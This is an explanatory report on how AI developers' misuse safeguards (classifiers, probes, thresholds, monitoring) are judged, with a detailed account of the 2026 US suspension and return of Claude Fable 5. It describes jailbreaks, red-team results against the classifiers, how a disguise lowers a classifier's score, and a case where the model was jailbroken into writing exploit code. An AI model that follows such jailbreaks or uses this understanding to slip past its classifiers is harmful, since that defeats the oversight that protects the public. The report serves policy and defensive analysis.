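# Judging an AI developer's safeguards before release, and how governments can misread the evidence

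## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the bodies that test them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. The skills that make it useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help a criminal, so developers add safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop harmful use. They train the model to decline certain requests, run separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, limit who may use the model, and review past traffic for signs of abuse. Before release, the developer claims that these safeguards are good enough, and government officials have to decide how much to believe that claim. One such claim was publicly disputed in June 2026, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5, suspended it three days later because of a US government order, and restored it on July 1.

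### One model in two forms

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, the company's program for defensive security work. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

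The split exists because much of computer security is dual use, meaning the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang both want a list of the holes in the hospital's software. A developer that can't tell them apart must either refuse the hospital or risk helping the gang. Vetting users solves part of this problem because the developer no longer has to guess a stranger's purpose from the text of a request. A developer can also offer more than two versions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on.

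This arrangement relies heavily on the safeguards. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group and said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public release therefore rested on the claim that the safeguards were sufficient, since Anthropic itself held that the model was too dangerous to release to everyone without them.

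### The path of one request

Anthropic repeated the pattern on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, describes the layers in some detail. If a user uploads a compiled program, which machines can run but people can barely read, and asks Fable 5.1 to look for security holes, Anthropic wants the system to block the request. The user may well own the program, but attackers more commonly work without source code than legitimate users do. Fable 5.1 will answer the same question about readable source code.

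The first safeguard is the model's own training to decline dangerous requests, which works imperfectly. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful prompts in seven languages, with the additional safeguards off and no product instructions, and the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. Anthropic's grading was deliberately strict, and it counted about one response in nineteen as harmful. With the standing instructions that the company uses on its own website, the harmless share rose to 99.53%. A model relying only on its training might comply with a request about a compiled program because the request mentions no crime.

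The next safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Fable 5.1 has a two-stage version. A probe, which is a small detector attached to the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer, screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged exchange, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains the reasons for this design. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed, and many false alarms are acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage. Anthropic put the extra computation for such a system at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

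When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user usually still gets an answer. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber capability tests that the company treats Fable 5.1's performance on such tasks as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. This inference is reasonable for users who don't try to evade the classifiers, but it doesn't cover those who have found a way around them.

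The last layer works after a conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests that look innocent individually. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version for a hypothetical developer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspended account, then a warning and a ban. A human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities, and the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks.

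Using several imperfect layers together is called defense in depth. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten (an invented figure), and missed them independently, only one in a thousand would get through all three. But independence is a strong assumption, since a disguise that works on one layer may work on the next. Anthropic reports some evidence for it in one pair of layers, its probes and its external classifiers, which tended to catch different things.

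### Where to set the threshold

In the simplest case, a classifier scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer picks. At any threshold, the classifier misses some harmful requests (false negatives) and blocks some harmless ones (false positives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

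Take an invented example. A service receives 100,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer considers three settings.

| Setting (invented figures) | Harmful requests missed, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 100 |
| Middle | 5 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 5,000 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 needless blocks for each extra catch. Moving from middle to strict catches only four more harmful requests and blocks another 4,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 for each extra catch. Under the strict setting, about 98% of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends on the harm a missed request can do. It would be absurd for a service concerned about rude poems, but it might be justified for one concerned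 about pathogens.

A safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a companion post, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Fable 5's classifiers should block everything in the "prohibited" class, such as ransomware or the sabotage of power and water systems, and everything in "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Most of the margin lies in "low-risk dual use", such as finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. The classifiers block a large fraction of these requests. "Benign" work such as debugging should go through, and a block there is probably a false positive.

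Anthropic shifted the boundary for biology after launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, retrained it, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Unlike a looser threshold, a better classifier can reduce needless blocks without letting more harm through. Anthropic says it achieved this, but for harmful queries it says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger", and gives no rate to compare with the 85%.

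Safeguards can block harmless requests. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, aimed mainly at questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries. The later two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the method, reports the same rate. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. That figure is far higher but only loosely comparable, since a session can hold many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of topics. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the cautious setting because Anthropic was never going to give the public an unguarded model. He argues that without the blocks, users would have had the weaker Opus all of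 the time instead of 5% of the time. That seems right for the average user, but the blocks affect some users far more than others. Even after the August change, Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

### Jailbreaks and uplift

A jailbreak, which some sources call a "bypass", is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviors, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of the behaviors the safeguards should block, so an attacker does not have to find a new jailbreak for every question.

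The size of the safety margin affects what a jailbreak means. In the invented example, someone who gets a request past the strict classifier may have obtained an answer that the lenient one would have given anyone. Anthropic calls this a "minor" jailbreak because it reaches only into the margin, and distinguishes it from a narrow jailbreak that extracts something harmful.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, defines it in a footnote as any prompt, script or surrounding software that lets a user interact with the model as if its safeguards were absent. Clymer and colleagues use a similar definition, but add that the method must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic used a looser definition, under which a universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors. A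 technique that unblocked all exploit-writing but nothing in biology would count as universal under the looser definition, but arguably not under the footnote's.

Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available. Choosing which tools to compare against is difficult. The British government's AI Safety Institute described its uplift studies as comparisons with existing tools such as internet search. Anthropic's launch post also mentions search engines, its policy on vulnerability finding compares Fable 5 with other widely available models, and its September system card compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 4.8. The same output can show different amounts of uplift against different baselines. Baselines also rise over time, so help that counted as serious uplift one year may count as none the next. Comparing a new model with one already on the market is fair, because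 attackers can use the old one too, but a developer that compared each model only with the previous release could report little uplift many times in a row while the total kept growing.

### The safeguard case and its judges

Most evidence about jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to defeat it as an adversary would. But an official cannot determine from a list of failed attacks how much risk is left. A safeguard case is meant to help officials judge that risk. It is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse acceptably low.

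In a worked example by Clymer and colleagues, a developer argues that its AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a stated threshold. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many hours each success takes. The developer then estimates how likely a novice would be to cause the harm after a given amount of effort, first without the assistant and then with a version that has no safeguards. The red-team results show how far the safeguards lower the second likelihood toward the first.

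Attackers also give up, so the developer needs to estimate how long they will keep trying. Let *w(t)* be the share of would-be attackers who stop after *t* hours and *c(t)* the chance of success within *t* hours. The overall chance of success is then the sum of *w(t)* × *c(t)* over all values of *t*. Safeguards work by lowering *c(t)*. The risk due to the release is the overall chance of success with the protected assistant minus the overall chance with no assistant.

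The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to get right. The red team has to be more skilled than the attackers it represents, the model has to behave in tests as it does in use, and the developer has to be able to repair a failing safeguard before the risk passes T (the example allows a month). The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic says its worries about Fable 5 extend to well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous biology, and a case built for novices would need new estimates to cover them.

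Several parties with different powers judge this evidence. The developer does most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. It also pays outside testers, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. In the United States, the government's tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI later in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests both models and safeguards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified a state tester on the grounds that developers had no common standard and that national security tests require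 sensitive knowledge. The British trade association techUK (2024) pointed out that AISI did not intend its evaluations as labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Political officials are the ones who can order a company to act, as the US government did with Fable 5, and they may know much less about the tests than the people who ran them.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People on all sides of disputes over AI safeguards tend to treat three separate questions as one: what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

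Evaluators measure capability with the safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, for instance, produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, in a test that left out some of the browser's own defenses. This figure does not describe what a member of the public gets from Fable 5.1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous skill, which would make strong safeguards unnecessary. Once the model has the skill, the developer needs a "control" case, which rests on the measures around the model.

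Safeguards must be switched on when they are tested, and the tests can measure either coverage or robustness. Coverage is whether the classifiers catch harmful requests that nobody has tried to disguise, and robustness is whether they hold up against someone trying to get past them. At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. According to a note under the chart, the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so this is a good result for coverage, but assessing robustness requires red-teaming.

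No experiment can settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer can estimate whether risk is above or below a threshold, T, but somebody has to choose T. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats deciding whether the evidence is sufficient as a separate final step. It leaves that decision to the developer but recommends that outsiders review the reasoning. Two officials could accept every number in a safeguard case and still disagree about release if one gave more weight to the hospitals and software firms that lose a defensive tool when a model isn't released.

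## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Nobody disputes when Fable 5 went offline or came back, but Anthropic and the government disagree about what they told each other in the hours before the shutdown. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to Anthropic, and both groups have an obvious reason to prefer their own version.

### Before the launch

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been quarreling for months. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company later disclosed this to investors in a share prospectus. The dispute was over a contract in which Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its models to control autonomous weapons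 or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

A second dispute was over who could use the earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI* for Fortune, write that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations. Citing the Washington Post, they write that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the government was already considering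 the measure it used on June 12 before Amazon reported anything.

On June 2, a week before the launch, Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It required agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. It's hard to say what honoring it would have required, because the framework was voluntary and did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out.

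A source close to Anthropic told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the company notified the government of the June 9 launch date several times and that the government did not object. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same, in a story Dawn carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Explicit approval is a stronger claim than a lack of objection, and none of these reports quotes an official confirming it. With the new framework still unbuilt, it is also unclear which office could have given formal approval.

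### From Amazon's researchers to the Treasury Secretary

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. During launch week, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the findings.

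The finding reached the government on Thursday, June 11. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a pre-scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks posed a danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other companies. Amazon gave officials its report that night.

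In this account, the warning was almost accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, cites a Politico source who said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Both accounts could be partly true, but they differ on whether officials were already looking for problems.

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they had found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. Anthropic believed on Friday night that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The difference matters because five companies that had each broken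 the safeguards independently would be far stronger evidence than five executives passing on Amazon's news. The public accounts don't establish which of the two happened.

The Commerce Department has played down the calls. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Neither official said when the tests took place. Amazon's report arrived on Thursday night and the export control letter went out late on Friday afternoon, so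 any testing of the reported technique before the letter took less than a day.

### Friday, June 12

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called a meeting of top White House officials, and the administration then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Citing Politico, Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several tense calls with Cairncross, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass that didn't defeat the safeguards as a whole. The officials were not persuaded, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

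According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick also phoned Amodei that day, at Trump's direction, to tell him that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Anthropic recorded receiving the letter at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that a particular export now needs a license. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a license before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said that letters of this kind don't require such a review.

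*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the use of these powers novel. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that letting someone use cloud software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, is not an export. But Lutnick's letter treated remote use of a model as an export. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada was suing to have the order thrown out.

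### Why the order cut off Americans too

The restriction allowed American citizens to use both models, but in practice they lost access along with everyone else because of a rule about "deemed exports". The rule counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address indicates a user's approximate location but not their citizenship.

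Suppose a software company in Ohio has 200 programmers with access to Fable 5, and three of them are Canadian. Every answer the model gives those three is an unlicensed export, but Anthropic sees only a business account in Ohio. To serve the other 197 lawfully, Anthropic would have to know who is typing and their nationality. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for all users. It could have built identity checks and readmitted Americans one by one, but that would have taken time, and each mistake would have risked a penalty.

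The same problem affected Mythos 5. Only a small group of vetted organizations had access to it, but those organizations employ foreign nationals. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed online.

The order did not literally require a global shutdown, but Anthropic chose one as the only safe way to comply. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

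### Where the accounts of that Friday conflict

Accounts differ on when the 90-minute deadline began. Axios places it in the 1 p.m. call, and Herrera and Nolan also put it before the letter. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts it from the letter at 5:20 p.m. That article draws on Axios, which later updated its story with more details, so The Decoder may have worked from an earlier version. The earlier time fits the other facts better. An order that took effect immediately leaves little room for a grace period. A deadline counted from the letter would have expired at about 6:50 p.m., three hours before users lost access, yet nobody has accused Anthropic of complying late. If the deadline was instead counted from 1 p.m., it expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the government sent the letter, and Anthropic let an ultimatum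 pass before it had received a legal order.

The sides also differ on how much the government explained. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Its source said the 1 p.m. caller mentioned only a "national security threat". Copies of the letter that reporters later obtained mostly support this. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters did find a reason in its copy, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Both reports could be right if the letter named a type of danger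 without tying it to anything Fable 5 had done.

Still, Anthropic knew about the jailbreak. Amazon had told the company about it, and Amodei spent part of Friday arguing about how serious it was. But he may not have known why the government considered it so serious. Semafor reported, as Nolan notes, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. If officials did suspect this and didn't tell Anthropic, the two sides were arguing about different risks.

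The sharpest disagreement is over whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Speaking to Axios, a source familiar with the administration's thinking summed up the company's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything". Another senior official told Politico that export controls came only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The source close to Anthropic said the company did not refuse to resolve the issue.

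The accounts conflict less when withdrawing the model is treated separately from fixing it. Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials asked, and no account from its side claims that it offered to. Whether it also refused to work on a fix is one side's word against the other's. The answer may depend on what people counted as a refusal, because Amodei insisted that the finding was minor, which can easily sound like refusing to do anything about it. A source close to the government's thinking said that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

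### The talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Tom Brown, a co-founder with a technical background, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and Cairncross, and later reviewed the model's behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. On Monday the staff met Cairncross and other officials at the Commerce Department. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

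The first round of talks had failed by Tuesday, with the controls still in place and the next steps unclear, Herrera and Nolan reported. Press accounts at the time said officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday, June 18, Politico was describing a possible deal that would restore the models and include a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

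The best description of the technical work comes from the US official who spoke to Axios. He said that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning, but CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, and it made further fixes. In his account, the heads of the agencies then gradually approved the result. Anthropic's timeline lists one improved classifier and no rejected first attempt. The official had an interest in showing that the government's pressure achieved something, and Anthropic had an interest in leaving out a rejection, so the omission is weak evidence for or against his account.

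Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognize and block the behavior described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too thin to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which would mean a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% ceiling that Anthropic's wording implies.) Neither figure measures how well the system would handle a new technique, and both fall well short of guardrails that nobody can bypass. Either the government gave up that demand or the press had overstated it.

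The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms over the following weeks.

### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. In a letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick credited the talks with "significant progress". He dropped the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for American organizations, listed in an annex, that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time.

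This order is understandable even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, because officials can check a list of named organizations far more easily than how well a classifier will hold up in public use. The exemption for foreign employees also removed the practical problem that had closed the model to American organizations.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach users such as a foreign military intelligence service. The word "now" suggests the department thought the risk had changed since June 12, but Lutnick did not say whether this was because of the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or fresh information.

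His letter to the company did list promises. According to passages quoted in Alberto's newsletter post *Fable is Back*, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that it also agreed to disclose malicious activity involving the two models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose a license if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The first condition is so broad that it hardly limits the department. The order had concerned only two products, but the resulting arrangement also covered models that did not exist yet.

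Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government partners earlier access to both the models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work alongside the government's testers. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and set aside computing power for government research. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and a program for outside researchers to submit new ones. Some of this continues nearly two years of work with the government.

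Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1 and was due to return later on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organizations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, including those abroad. In its prospectus, which Reuters saw in the fall, Anthropic warns investors that similar government actions could happen again.

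### CAISI's reported verdict

When Anthropic announced the return, it wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be an important finding, because the old safeguards were the ones in place when the government stepped in. But the wording comes from Anthropic's announcement, which CIO Dive quoted in its coverage, and CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. Anthropic did not say how long the researchers tested, what they tried or what they compared the safeguards with.

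Lutnick's public statements don't confirm Anthropic's claim. He wrote on June 30 that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Approval implies that the department considered the safeguards good enough, which is a weaker claim than Anthropic's and doesn't address the old safeguards. He determined in his June 26 letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, but that letter cleared only Mythos 5 for use by selected organizations.

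The reported praise also appears to conflict with the US official's statement that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's changes inadequate, though both can be true. A tester might find a system very hard to break in general, harder than any rival's, and still reject a patch that fails to fix one particular vulnerability. The two remarks may also date from different weeks. When Kessler defended the controls before Congress, he named CAISI as the place where the Commerce Department assesses such risks. Anthropic therefore cites CAISI's testing as proof that its safeguards were strong all along, while the department cites CAISI's role to defend its decision to restrict the model. Without CAISI's own report, outsiders can't tell how much support it gave to either.

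## The developer's case that its safeguards were adequate

Anthropic made its argument most compactly in the statement it published on the night of June 12, after the government's order. By then the company was defending itself, but the argument was not new. The launch post had already conceded that some jailbreaks would probably always be possible, and said the aim was to make them slow and costly enough to catch. Shortened and numbered, the argument in Anthropic's statement is:

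1. No developer can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak.
2. Good safeguards can keep jailbreaks narrow, or make universal ones very expensive to find.
3. Monitoring quickly detects and shuts down the attacks that succeed anyway.
4. The released model therefore adds little risk beyond that of models already in use.

Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were adequate and that the release was justified. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that the risk from models already in use is acceptable, which the company did not defend.

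### No model resists every jailbreak

Anthropic wrote only that it "suspects" perfect resistance is out of reach for any developer. Testing can't prove this, but repeated safeguard failures make it more likely, and there have been many. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests, and every system tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. After Fable 5's release, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found it more robust than Opus 4.8 but still breakable.

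Outsiders can check this claim more easily than the other three, because they can test any model on the market. If it is true, an official learns very little from hearing that a model has a working jailbreak, since every other model has one too. But a model with one trivial gap and a model with no working safeguards both fall short of perfect resistance, so the claim can't justify releasing either.

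### The tests before release

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks for its testers, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or breaking into a target system. It picked tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The testers then tried to get the protected model to carry them out. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one task, while a universal one, for this purpose, unlocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Anthropic's June system card for the two models gives these results:

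| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5, launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful single answers, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
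| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers (model not specified) | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
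| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

The largest number in the table comes from a different model. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours, but did not mention that the public part of the bounty attacked Opus 4.8. Anthropic probably used that model because Fable 5 was still unreleased. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier as Fable 5, but its probe had to be trained separately on its own internal computations. Anthropic believes the two systems are similar, but no one outside the company can check this.

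The 1,000 hours are also Anthropic's estimate, based on the number of attempts. The average across 100,000 attempts is 36 seconds, so many were probably quick variations rather than patient work on a long attack. Anthropic notes that participants could not automate their attacks through the API, the interface that programs use to reach the model, or rewind a conversation after a block. It also notes that the private bounty was brief and admitted only people who had passed a verification check.

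Anthropic's automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. This is the clearest evidence that the new safeguards were an improvement, because Anthropic ran the same kind of attack on each model. However, Anthropic also trained the Fable 5 classifiers on attacks generated by its own automated red-teamers. If those red-teamers resembled the attacker in the test, the 5% figure would understate how often an unfamiliar attacker succeeds.

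AISI's result is the most informative because its testers were independent and attacked the launch version of the safeguards. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, and they were still working on that when Fable 5 came out. AISI called these findings interim and warned that the time its testers needed does not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

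Anthropic wrote in the same system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They failed within hours if a single harmful answer counts as failure, but lasted as long as AISI had been testing if only a complete attack counts. Anthropic favors the second standard, and it weighted the classifiers' training toward long tasks because those make widespread abuse possible. That is reasonable for an attacker who needs the model to do everything, but a skilled attacker may need help with only one difficult step.

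The unnamed partner's perfect score seems to conflict with AISI's quick success on the same kind of request, probably because the partner used 30 techniques that were already public, while AISI's experts developed their own. The safeguards seem good at stopping known methods, but that is little evidence that they would stop new ones.

Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit also complicates Anthropic's claim, in a note in the launch post, that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks "on our production system" for more complex and realistic tasks. The claim may be literally true, since Trajectory Labs mostly worked on the stand-in. But if the stand-in is similar enough to the production system for its 1,000 uneventful hours to count in Fable 5's favor, a working browser exploit on the same kind of stand-in should count against the model.

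In the June 12 statement, Anthropic said the US government, AISI, private organizations and its own staff had done thousands of hours of red-teaming in total. The system card accounts for only part of that. It gives no hours for the internal work, and its section on robustness names no US government tester, so outsiders have to take the total on trust.

The claim that jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be narrow or expensive rests on tests, some of them independent. There is good evidence that reliable, complete attacks were hard to find in the time available, but weaker evidence about how long that would last. Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

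### How the margin and the fallback limit a jailbreak

The safety margin makes a jailbreak less useful as well as less likely. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and the truly harmful ones score at least 70 (invented figures). If the developer blocks everything above 60, a disguise that lowers the score by 25 points lets a harmful request that scored 70 through at 45. If the developer blocks everything above 30, the same request is still blocked at 45. The disguise would still work on a request that scored 50, but that request was probably harmless.

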